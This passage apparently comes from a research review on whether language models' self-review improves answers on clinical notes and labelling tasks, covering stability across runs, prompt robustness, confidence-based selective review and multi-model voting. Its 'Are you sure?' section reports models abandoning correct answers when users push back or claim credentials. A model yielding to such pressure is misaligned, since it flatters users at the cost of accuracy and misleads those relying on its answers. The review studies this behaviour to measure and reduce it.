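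Wang and colleagues compared five formats for the same hospital records, using plain prompts and four models. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with comma-separated rows, Qwen3-235B with JSON and Gemini-2-Flash with the headed lists. JSON beat the comma-separated rows by up to 0.064 for Qwen, on scores that run from 0 to 1. The smaller Qwen3-8B did well with both JSON and the lists. So changing the format can noticeably affect a model's first answers, and which format works best depends on the model. A comparison of reviews across formats would need several models to avoid mistaking one model's results for a general rule.

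### The missing experiment

To test the hypothesis directly, an experiment would vary the form of the input, the reasoning demand and the review, and hold everything else constant. It could work like this:

1. Write a list of facts for each invented or anonymized patient, including irrelevant ones.
2. Turn each list into a record and a note. Have people who have not seen the list extract the facts from both versions, and discard any case where the two sets differ.
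3. Write an easy and a hard question for each case, with the same answer options. For the woman who fell, the easy question could be whether a doctor had prescribed apixaban, and the hard one whether she was taking a blood thinner at the time of the fall.
4. Have each model answer both questions from both versions, then review its answers with the same prompt.
5. Run a re-generation control, so that ordinary variation between answers does not count as an effect of the review.

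The check in step 2 is stricter than it looks because both versions must require the same reasoning. The original note about the fall includes when the apixaban ran out, but the record sketched earlier gives only a dispensing date and a number of days, so the model has to work out when the supply ended. To match them, either the note would have to give the dispensing date and the number of days in a sentence, or the record would need a field for when the supply ran out.

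The analysis would have to compare fix and break rates as well as gains. Suppose that a review fixes 30% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones in every condition, so that it works equally well on records and notes:

| | First-pass accuracy | Reflection gain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, record | 95% | −3.25 points |
| Easy question, note | 90% | −1.5 points |
| Hard question, record | 75% | +3.75 points |
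| Hard question, note | 60% | +9 points |

The gain is by far the largest for hard questions about notes, as the hypothesis predicts. The gap between notes and records is also wider for hard questions (5.25 points) than for easy ones (1.75 points). But this is only because the models made more errors on the notes. For someone who just wants better answers, that would still be reason enough to review hard notes.

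### How many cases it would take

The number of cases needed depends mainly on how often the review changes whether an answer is right. Each answer scores +1 if the review corrects it, −1 if the review makes it wrong and 0 otherwise, and the average score is the reflection gain. If the review changes whether 10% of answers are right, the variance of the score is 0.10 minus the square of the gain, which is negligible when the gain is small.

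For each case, subtract the score on the record from the score on the note. If the changes in the two forms are independent, their variances add up to 0.20. The number of cases needed to detect a difference of 2 percentage points is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.20 / 0.02² ≈ 3,900

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With two forms, two questions and three calls for each answer (the first pass, the review and the re-generation), testing one model would take about 47,000 calls.

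The number of cases needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 5% of answers change, half as many are enough. To detect a difference of 1 point, the experimenters need four times the original estimate. Changes may also be correlated across forms, since a case that is hard for a model as a note may also be hard as a record. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of cases needed.

These 3,900 cases would show whether the gain differs between notes and records at one level of difficulty. Another part of the hypothesis is that prose and difficulty together produce the largest gain. Testing whether the gap between notes and records is wider for hard questions takes four scores per case instead of two, which doubles the variance and raises the number of cases to about 7,800. Comparing fix rates also takes many cases, because only wrong first answers count. In the example above, 3,900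 cases would leave 975 wrong first answers on hard questions about records and 1,560 about notes, enough to detect a difference in fix rates of about 5 points.

Most existing studies are much too small to compare the two forms. Under the same assumptions, the smallest detectable difference in gain is about 5.7 points with the 489 liver-cancer reports and about 8 points with the 250 event-order passages that people and models reviewed. StructFact would be large enough. Someone could rewrite its tables as prose and run the existing review on both versions, although the models may remember some of the facts from Wikipedia.

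A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that tests different input forms both with and without a review, let alone one that also varies reasoning demand. Wang and colleagues tested a plain prompt in five formats but a reflection prompt in only one of them. Testing the reflection prompt in the other four would have shown whether its effect depends on the format.

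## Whether predictions become more stable

A robust model would still answer "no" about the woman who fell if it were run again on the same note, if someone misspelled a word or rephrased the question, or if a doctor replied "Are you sure?" Experiments with "Are you sure?" compare the model's answers before and after that reply. Most experiments with repeated runs or corrupted prompts don't ask the model to review its answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about reflection.

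### Repeated runs

Models answer differently from run to run mainly because they choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that score essays, this randomness accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how frontier models analyse customer feedback, cites evidence that outputs can still vary on hosted services with supposedly deterministic settings.

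Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation, so a review meant to stabilise predictions should at least work better than that. In the essay-scoring study, changing the temperature from 0.7 to zero moved the average score by no more than 9 points in 1,000 for any of the 11 models checked. Stable scores can still be wrong. For nine of the study's twelve models, a single score was already reliable by the study's standard, yet each model's scores were biased in its own direction. Repeating the scoring makes a biased estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

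Answers also change between runs when nobody asks for a review. *Accuracy and reliability of Manus, ChatGPT, and Claude in case-based dental diagnosis* reports how three AI systems answered 117 cases on two occasions:

| | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 105 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 79 | 8 | 11 | 19 |
| Claude | 105 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

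ChatGPT gained three cases, with what looks like a fix rate of 37% and a break rate of 9%.

Few studies compare agreement across runs before and after a model reviews its answers. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* comes close. It tested three older models on extracting data from medical studies in separate sessions, using an ordinary prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a self-reflection prompt. Background details matched across sessions 76% of the time for GPT-4o, 90% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Outcome data matched 45%, 66% and 57% of the time, respectively. These averages show how much stability depends on what the model has to extract, but they do not isolate the effect of the reflection prompt.

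*Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction* reports an experiment in which two models reviewed their own predictions on structured input, using three random seeds. GPT-4.1-mini performed considerably worse after the review, while TAP-GPT, a model tuned for this kind of table, performed about as well as before. The paper describes TAP-GPT's result as greater prediction stability, but it compares performance, which can stay the same even when individual predictions change.

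Even outside information doesn't reliably make answers more consistent. *Guideline-augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* tested several OpenAI models on questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery, asking each question three times. With medical guidelines added to the prompt, GPT-5.2 was fully consistent on 80.4% of questions, up from 66.7% without them, but the margins of error overlap widely. GPT-4o's share fell from 80.4% to 78.4%.

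### How agreement can rise while accuracy falls

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, two independent runs agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The agreement rate is 68% whether *p* is 80% or 20%, so it depends on how far *p* is from 50% but not on whether the model is usually right or wrong.

Reviewing its answers can make a model more consistent by making it wrong more often. Suppose the model gets one note right in half of its runs, so two runs agree 50% of the time. A review changes 40% of the right answers to wrong ones and 10% of the wrong answers to right ones. After one round, the model is right in 35% of runs, and two runs agree 54.5% of the time. If the rates stay the same, further rounds move accuracy on this note towards 20% and agreement towards 68%.

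Predictions can become more stable because every run reviews the same note with the same prompt, which gives the model another chance to settle on its most likely reading. With the note about the fall, a run that first focused on the empty supply might return to the words "switched her to apixaban" and change its answer to yes. A run that had already answered yes would be unlikely to change. This fits what Tao and colleagues found on MalAlgoQA, where the models' explanations moved closer to their usual ones after a review. But when Li and colleagues added critiques, GPT-3.5 followed the majority of its earlier answers less often.

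A review can also reduce agreement between runs. If the model gets a note right in 90% of runs, two runs agree 82% of the time. A review that changes 20% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of the wrong ones lowers accuracy on that note to 75% and agreement to 62.5%. Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on medical questions rose and fell from round to round, and they suggest that long chains of reviews may make answers less stable, particularly for smaller models.

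The effect is easier to see over a whole set of predictions. Take 100 notes with one yes-or-no question each. On 60 of them, the model is right in every run. On the other 40, it is right half of the time, so two runs agree on about 20 of these. Agreement is 80%, and so is accuracy. Now add a review that settles 20 of the unsteady notes on a single answer and leaves the other 20 as they were:

| | Agreement between two runs | Accuracy | Right in every run |
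|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Review settles 20 notes on the wrong answer | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Review settles 20 notes on the right answer | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Someone who measured only agreement between runs could not tell a harmful review from a helpful one. The harmful review also makes errors harder to find. Before the review, all the errors were in the 40 notes whose answers varied between runs, so a person could have found them by running the model several times and checking those notes. After the review, about 30 answers are wrong in a typical run, and 20 of those are on notes where every run gives the same answer.

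*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured this loss of independence in groups of three AI agents. The agents answered each question separately, then either debated it or revised their own answers without seeing the others'. After twelve rounds, three debating agents carried as much independent evidence as 1.02 to 1.07 separate voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that revised alone. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common, whichever model the agents used.

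Private reflection therefore preserved far more independence than debate. It still lowered Llama's accuracy, and even 2.10 is well short of three. The review probably didn't cause all of that shortfall, because runs of the same model tend to share mistakes before any review.

### Changed wording

Repeating an identical prompt can make a model look much more stable than it is, because repetition doesn't show how much the answers depend on the prompt's wording. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* measured how differently a range of open models rated people and AI on several qualities. For the typical model, all repeated answers to a prompt were identical 71% of the time. Rating differences calculated from odd-numbered repeats had a correlation of 0.98 with those from even-numbered repeats, but the average correlation between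 differently worded prompts was only 0.53.

One possible remedy is to ask for stability in the prompt. Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, tried this with three open models and six invented emergency cases, such as pneumonia progressing to sepsis. Each case unfolded in three stages, and at each stage the model assigned probabilities to ten diagnoses and eight actions. Harada compared a neutral prompt with 20 light variations in politeness, urgency, tone and similar features, then repeated the comparison with an added instruction meant to reduce stylistic variation and keep the model close to the evidence.

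The distance in the table is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Each cell gives the result without the stabilising instruction, then with it.

| | Average distance from neutral prompt | Preferred action changed, last stage | Usable comparisons out of 1,080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.173 → 0.126 | 38.9% → 25.3% | 1,080 → 1,080 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.306 → 0.303 | 47.1% → 53.3% | 845 → 967 |
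| gpt-oss 20B | 0.243 → 0.234 | 58.4% → 52.9% | 758 → 489 |

The instruction clearly made predictions more stable only for Gemma. For gpt-oss, the small improvement is doubtful. Harada could compare two replies only if both followed the required format, and with the instruction more than half of the comparisons had to be excluded. If the formatting failures were concentrated in the least stable cases, the remaining comparisons would make the model look more stable than it was.

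At the last stage, Gemma's stated first-choice action was the one it had given the highest probability only about 40% of the time, with or without the instruction. A model's answers can thus be fairly stable across prompts even when parts of a single reply conflict. Harada did not measure whether any of the diagnoses or actions were right, so Gemma's improvement is in consistency alone. The instruction was part of the original prompt and did not ask the model to review an answer.

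### Repairing the input

Some of the best results on robustness come from having a model correct damaged text before it answers. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) damaged the instructions for three tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). An error in the instruction is especially harmful because the same instruction is used for every item. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, two small models from before 2025.

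One program changed letters, turning "classify" into "clahsify". Another replaced words with near-synonyms, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". Both searched for the edits that hurt performance most, so the results are close to the worst case rather than typical of ordinary typing errors.

In self-denoising, the model receives the damaged instruction with a few examples of repairs and writes a corrected version, which then replaces the original. The iterated form repeats this until the instruction stops changing, or for at most five rounds. The researchers compared it with several alternatives:

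- **Instruction ensembling** has the model write several versions of the instruction, answers with each, and takes a majority vote.
- **Representation alignment** trains the model so that a damaged instruction produces internal activity similar to that of the clean one.
- **Perplexity smoothing** replaces important words with others that make the instruction more probable as a piece of text.

The first two columns of numbers show the accuracy lost, as a percentage of the accuracy with clean instructions. For example, a 10% loss would take a model from 90% accuracy to 81%.

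| Method | Loss with changed letters | Loss with replaced words | Average reduction in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |
| Instruction ensembling | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Iterated self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Iterated self-denoising, with training | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

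Without extra training, self-denoising's lead comes entirely from instructions with changed letters. It recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost to changed letters but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words, where it tied with ensembling and did slightly worse than alignment. This is probably because "clahsify" is visibly wrong and has one obvious correction, whereas nothing in "Estimating the emotion of the given text" looks wrong. Training on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean text helped most with replaced words. Some of those pairs came from the same collection as the test instructions, which may have made the test easier.

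Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, applied a similar idea to the question instead of the instruction. They illustrate the problem with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost accuracy when a few letters in a question changed places. Their method, RoP, works as follows:

1. A language model damages some sample questions in five ways.
2. An automatic procedure uses the damaged and original versions to write an instruction for correcting such errors.
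3. The model uses that instruction to correct a new question.
4. The model answers the corrected question with a second prompt, which the same procedure has optimised for the task.

With undamaged questions and a standard prompt, average accuracy on six sets of arithmetic problems was 84.3%. The table shows the averages with damaged questions:

| Damage | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | RoP |
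|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled or changed letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Lookalike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

Irrelevant facts did the most damage, and RoP had its largest lead on questions containing them. In one example, a question about Ruby's age also mentions that she bought a $45 clock nine years ago and plans to replace it in seven years. Chain-of-thought prompting did not protect against such facts. On the other kinds of altered text, it achieved much of RoP's improvement, and nearly all of it when words were out of order.

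RoP's results are hard to attribute to repair alone, because the optimised prompt in the last step might have raised accuracy even without any correction, and the correction instruction came from examples of the same five kinds of damage used in the test. A hospital would not know in advance what would be wrong with its notes. Removing irrelevant facts from free text is also risky, because a model that treats the question as one about prescriptions could delete the sentence about the apixaban running out.

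Repairing an input is different from reviewing an answer. The model repairs the misspelling "apxiaban" by comparing it with normal language, before it has an answer that could bias it. To correct a wrong "yes" about the fall, it has to compare a well-formed answer with everything the note implies. Correcting spelling doesn't require judging whether the patient was still taking her tablets, so success at repair is no evidence that a review would work.

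Agrawal and colleagues report that their methods barely changed accuracy when the instruction was already clean, whereas a model that reviews its own answers often changes correct ones to incorrect ones.

### "Are you sure?"

Like a review, a challenge from a user requires the model to keep or change its answer without new evidence. It also adds social pressure, because people rarely question an answer they believe. The best-known early test is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), which used ten models that newer ones have since overtaken. In each conversation, a model classified a piece of text, a simulated user questioned the answer, and the model confirmed or changed it. If the model's reply was unclear, the simulated user asked for a final answer.

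Over 67,640 conversations on seven tasks, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. Those headline figures combine mild and forceful challenges:

| Challenge | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 points |
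| User claims a doctorate in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 points |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 points |

The plain question is the closest to a neutral review, and it lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Adding "I don't think so" nearly tripled the loss. With every wording, the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the changes were not random. Accuracy still fell because the models started with more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4 started at 88.4% and changed 10.4% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. It also changed 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could raise it by at most about 3.5 points.

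The challenges also pushed some models towards a particular label. In a set of yes-or-no questions about law, 99.8% of the changes that Llama 2 7B made were from yes to no, while 99.5% of PaLM's were from no to yes. If two runs of Llama disagreed at first, a challenge could make them agree on no, whatever the contract said. After fine-tuning on synthetic conversations of this kind, the open model Mistral-7B lost 60% less accuracy when challenged.

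Some later models kept their answers when questioned. Alohali, Almusaeeb and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-based LLMs surpass average human performance on medical social skills*, asked five models 40 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, on subjects such as ethics and communication, and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, changed 12 answers, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 77.5%. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the full version of o1 changed none.

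Alohali and colleagues report that three out of four of o1-preview's changes ended in a wrong answer. Together with the two scores, this means that the model changed 8 of its 36 right answers to wrong ones, corrected 3 of its 4 wrong answers and replaced the other with a different wrong answer. It detected its own errors rather well, since it changed all 4, but its score still fell by 5 questions. That drop is uncertain, because a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

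The paper's measure of self-agreement, kappa, exaggerates the contrast. o1-preview's kappa was about 0.02, close to chance, although the model kept 28 of its 40 answers. That value matches a comparison of only whether each answer was right or wrong, in which scores of 90% and 77.5% would agree 72% of the time by chance. The four other models had a perfect kappa of 1 but together confirmed 21 wrong answers, ten of them GPT-4's. Alohali and colleagues conclude that o1 had overcome its predecessor's tendency to overcorrect, but o1 made only one error in its 40 answers, so its ability to correct errors was barely tested.

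The effect has also appeared in diagnosis. In *Too agreeable to be accurate?* (2026), Samsel, Dharma and colleagues tested ten language models on written patient cases. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) report in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* that the models were less accurate overall after being asked "Are you sure?" with no new clinical information, and that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Di Palma and colleagues give no counts, so their account supports the direction of the effect but not its size. They sensibly conclude that asking a model to reconsider its answer is no substitute for checking it against outside evidence.

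Researchers usually explain such changes as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that models learn in training. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, propose that models also change their answers because they are uncertain. The FlipFlop results fit that explanation, since models changed wrong answers more often, and so does o1-preview's behaviour. If a program requests the review with a neutral prompt, a model that changes its answers to agree with the user might keep them, while one that changes them out of uncertainty would probably still do so.

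The number of challenges matters as well as their wording. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had users push back harder at each turn of a medical conversation and scored ten models' resistance each time. Scoring every turn can reveal a model that resists one challenge but gives in to the next.

Newer models still sometimes yield when users challenge a correct answer. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge*, a preprint from May 2026, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on 200 invented patient cases. Simulated users challenged treatment answers that were initially unanimous and correct. The models yielded in 7.1% of responses, with rates ranging from 2.4% to 15.3% by model. Because every case began with a correct answer, the study did not measure how often a challenge leads a model to correct a wrong one.

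The rate also depended on who the user claimed to be, ranging from 1.7% for the least persuasive persona to 19.3% for a medical student. A user's identity is not evidence of which treatment is correct, so this dependence is a robustness failure even in models that rarely change their answers.

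## When to use a review and what to use instead

A review requires at least one extra call per case and can change right answers to wrong ones, so it makes sense to first try remedies that use less compute. Improving the first prompt usually uses the least.

### Complete the instructions

Researchers who need people to label text write a codebook that defines each label, describes the setting and gives worked examples. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) turned three codebooks from experimental economics into prompts. One is for judging whether a player's chat message contains a promise. The other two are for judging how many steps of reasoning about other players a message shows, one in a voting game and the other in a set of coordination games. In March and April 2026, they made about 703,000 calls to four models: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and a large and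 a small version of the open model Qwen 3.5.

The table shows how often GPT 5.4 agreed with the human annotators. The short prompt describes the labels in about a line, while the full prompt contains the codebook's text. Three rows combine published scores with published differences, so their values may be off by 0.1 points.

| GPT 5.4 | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
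| Short prompt | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Short prompt, extra reasoning | 82.7% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
| Short prompt, worked examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
| Full prompt | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full prompt, extra reasoning | 73.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Full prompt, worked examples | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

With the full codebook and its examples, GPT 5.4 agreed with the annotators on 82% to 88% of messages. The paper reports that range for all four models, but in its results the other three range from 68% to 87%.

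Extra reasoning made no reliable difference to GPT 5.4's scores once the model had the codebook's text. With the short prompt, extra reasoning raised two scores and lowered the one for the voting game by 11.5 points, perhaps because the longer reasoning relied on the model's own interpretation of the levels. The other three models gained 6.5 to 9.4 points on promises from extra reasoning, even with the full text.

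Çelebi and Penczynski tested reasoning settings, which change how much a model thinks before it answers. They did not test a separate review, which might help where longer reasoning does not. But if the prompt leaves a label undefined, the model still has to guess its meaning on a second pass. The scores also somewhat overstate performance, because the study counted only messages on which two annotators had agreed, which leaves out the most ambiguous ones.

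For the note about the woman who fell, a codebook would define "taking a blood thinner" so that a prescription alone does not count. It would also specify what to answer when the note lacks this information and how to classify borderline cases, such as a patient who took her tablets until yesterday but missed this morning's dose. Many apparent reasoning errors on clinical notes may be disagreements about such definitions, and one sentence in the first prompt resolves these disagreements for every case without extra calls.

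Çelebi and Penczynski suggest rewording instructions to test whether they are complete. If the rewording makes little difference, the prompt probably contains what the model needs. They compared accuracy, but a tester should also count how many labels changed.

### Check whether the model already reviews itself

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reasoning models gain by reviewing an answer before giving it. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another language model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such line as reflection. People who checked 100 of the solutions agreed with 94% of the markings.

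More than 90% of the reflections ended with the answer they started from, or another correct form of it. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Many of the reflections behind the 2% started from a right answer and had nothing to fix, so the figure doesn't measure how often reflection corrects a wrong answer. A later experiment with two small models comes closer to measuring this. After further training, they followed a wrong answer with a right one between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time. The eight original models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is backwards if the purpose is to catch errors.

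Yet training a model on solutions full of reflection does make it more accurate. To find out why, Kang and colleagues cut solutions short after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained the two small models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on six answers per solution scored about 4 points higher than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

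Their explanation is that a solution with many reflections shows the model several routes to the same answer, which helps it solve new problems on the first attempt. They did not test this directly, but another of their results fits it. Increasing the share of training solutions in which reflection corrected an error, from none to all, did not make the models better at correcting errors.

With a reasoning model, a separate review often repeats a check that the model has already made and that changed little. The built-in check still helps somewhat. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, it used 30% fewer tokens but lost 3.8 points of accuracy.

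Models can also reflect too much. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted phrases such as "Wait" in the output of early open reasoning models. On AIME competition problems, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 414 reflections per problem and got 10% right. With five worked examples in the prompt, it averaged fewer than three reflections and got 43.3% right. Hundreds of reflections on one problem seem more like a loop than checking, so the examples may have helped mainly by preventing the loop. They did not help every model, and the accuracy of one with 8 billion parameters fell from 36.7% to 23.3% on the same problems.

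Two studies from the autumn of 2026 added a separate review to much newer models. In the first, *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to choose among four designs for part of a computer system. The models could consult a simulator in which the researchers had put a flaw. The flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design in half of the problems and left its recommendation correct in the rest. Each model made 174 choices and then reviewed them without being told which were wrong.

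The review corrected 31 of GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong choices and made 10 of its right ones wrong, a net gain of 12 points. For GPT-5.6 Terra, it corrected 17 and made 15 wrong, a net gain of 1 point. Much of Sol's improvement may have come from reading the flawed code, which it had opened in only 4% of first passes but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review. Hwang and colleagues did not compare the review with a second independent attempt, and they acknowledge that their results cannot show whether a review is better than other uses of the same computation.

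In the second study, *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between two plans for a research project. An AI agent had proposed one plan. The other followed a senior researcher's correction and counted as the right answer. The models could read the project's records. They then reviewed each choice twice, again without feedback.

| 2,480 choices by five models | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy afterwards |
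|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

Accuracy rose by almost 5 points after the first review, but the break rate (31%) was higher than the fix rate (28%). At those rates, a review helps only if accuracy starts below about 47%. These models started below that, partly because Sun and colleagues had selected cases on which models' answers varied. Nearly all of the gain came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose accuracy rose from 29.2% to 52.0% after the first review and fell to 42.7% after the second. The other four models gained about 0.3 points on average from the first review.

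Both studies involve long technical records and choices between designs or plans, which are quite different from labelling a clinical note. But they show that newer reasoning models still change some correct answers to wrong ones during review, and that a good result for one model is weak evidence of how a related model will perform.

### Review only the doubtful cases

A review helps most where the first pass is often wrong, so it may be better to review only some of the cases. Suppose a model labels 1,000 notes. It is doubtful about 200 of them, and half of those answers are right. It is confident about the other 800, and 90% of those answers are right. In both groups, the review corrects 20% of the wrong answers and makes 5% of the right answers wrong.

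| | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 doubtful cases | 100 | 20 | 5 | +15 |
| 800 confident cases | 720 | 16 | 36 | −20 |
| All 1,000 cases | 820 | 36 | 41 | −5 |

Reviewing every case takes 1,000 extra calls and leaves five fewer correct answers. Reviewing only the doubtful cases takes 200 extra calls and adds 15 correct answers. At these rates, a review corrects as many answers as it spoils when initial accuracy is 80%, so only groups of cases that start below 80% are worth reviewing.

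The example assumes that both groups have the same rates, but a review may break more of the doubtful answers because they are unstable. If the break rate in that group were 15%, the gain would shrink from 15 answers to 5, and at 20% it would disappear. The gain also depends on sorting the cases well. If the 200 cases were picked at random, 82% of the answers would already be right, and reviewing them would lose about one answer.

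Selective review also leaves confident errors uncorrected. In the example, nobody reviews 80 of the 180 wrong answers. If the model misses the sentence about the empty supply, it may predict with near certainty that the woman was taking apixaban, and nobody would review her note.

**Measuring doubt.** You can measure a model's doubt by asking how confident it is, or by looking at the probability it gave to the token it chose, such as the letter of an exam option. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams, using nine models from 2024. When asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, every model typically gave 90 or more, whether or not its answer was right.

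The researchers used AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, to measure how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence scored between 0.51 and 0.70, and token probability between 0.71 and 0.87. GPT-4o scored highest on both. The next table splits its answers at the cut-off that worked best for each signal, with shares calculated from the published rates.

| GPT-4o | Share of questions flagged as doubtful | Accuracy when flagged | Accuracy when not flagged | Share of errors flagged |
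|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 38% | 79% | 95% | 74% |
| Token probability | 28% | 66% | 98% | 87% |

This difference determines whether selective review is worthwhile. Bentegeac and colleagues did not test a review, but we can estimate its effect on GPT-4o's accuracy using the rates from the example (20% fixed, 5% broken). Reviewing every question would lower accuracy by about 2.2 points. Reviewing only the questions flagged by token probability would raise it by 1 point, and reviewing only those flagged by stated confidence would raise it by 0.1. The second gain is so small because 79% of the answers flagged by stated confidence are already right, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

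These cut-offs came from the same questions they sorted, so they would probably do a little worse on new ones. GPT-4o's best cut-off for token probability rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a probability of 99% counted as doubtful. Such a cut-off would be hard to guess without labeled cases.

Not every provider discloses token probabilities, and the method suits answers that consist of one token. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that reasoning models complicate it further because they spread their decision over many steps. By the time such a model writes "yes", its reasoning may have made that word nearly certain. Another option, which works with any model, is to run the first pass two or three times and flag the cases where the answers differ, but the extra calls may cost more than the review.

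**Learning which cases to review.** A program can also combine several signals from the first answer and learn from labeled examples when a review is likely to help. Zhang tried this with 29 open models on three tasks: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which the model decides whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. His results include a clear success, a near tie and a failure:

| Model and task | Keep every first answer | Review every answer | Review selected answers |
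|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On BoolQ, the selection kept many useful changes and blocked many harmful ones, but on Corr2Cause it gave up a gain of almost 28 points. Llama's first score on the mathematics problems is suspiciously low, since the older Llama-3 8B scored 71% or more on the same problems in other studies. Many of Llama's first answers may have been cut off or unreadable, in which case the review fixed the output more than the reasoning.

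Zhang also had a program choose one of the three policies for each combination of model and task. In 10 of 82 combinations, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers. Zhang could not confirm for every result that the test cases were separate from those used to fit the program, so the successes may be overstated. A simple cut-off on one signal is easier to check and needs fewer labels.

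### Compare votes, other models and outside checks

Even for doubtful cases, a review may not be the best use of the model calls it requires. An alternative is to ask several models and take the answer most of them give. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction* with 30 German outpatient reports on patients with multiple sclerosis. Models from three companies extracted 18 facts from each report, such as the date of the first symptoms, the current treatment and how far the patient could walk. A value counted as the consensus if at least two models gave it.

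| Errors in 540 values | First prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 72 | 60 |
| o3-mini | 60 | 52 |
| Consensus of the three | – | 36 |

The improved prompt reduced errors before any voting. For example, it included an instruction to give a drug's active substance instead of its trade name, and errors about the current treatment fell from 9–12 per model to 2. Further changes to the prompt eventually stopped helping, but the consensus made 16 fewer errors than the best single model.

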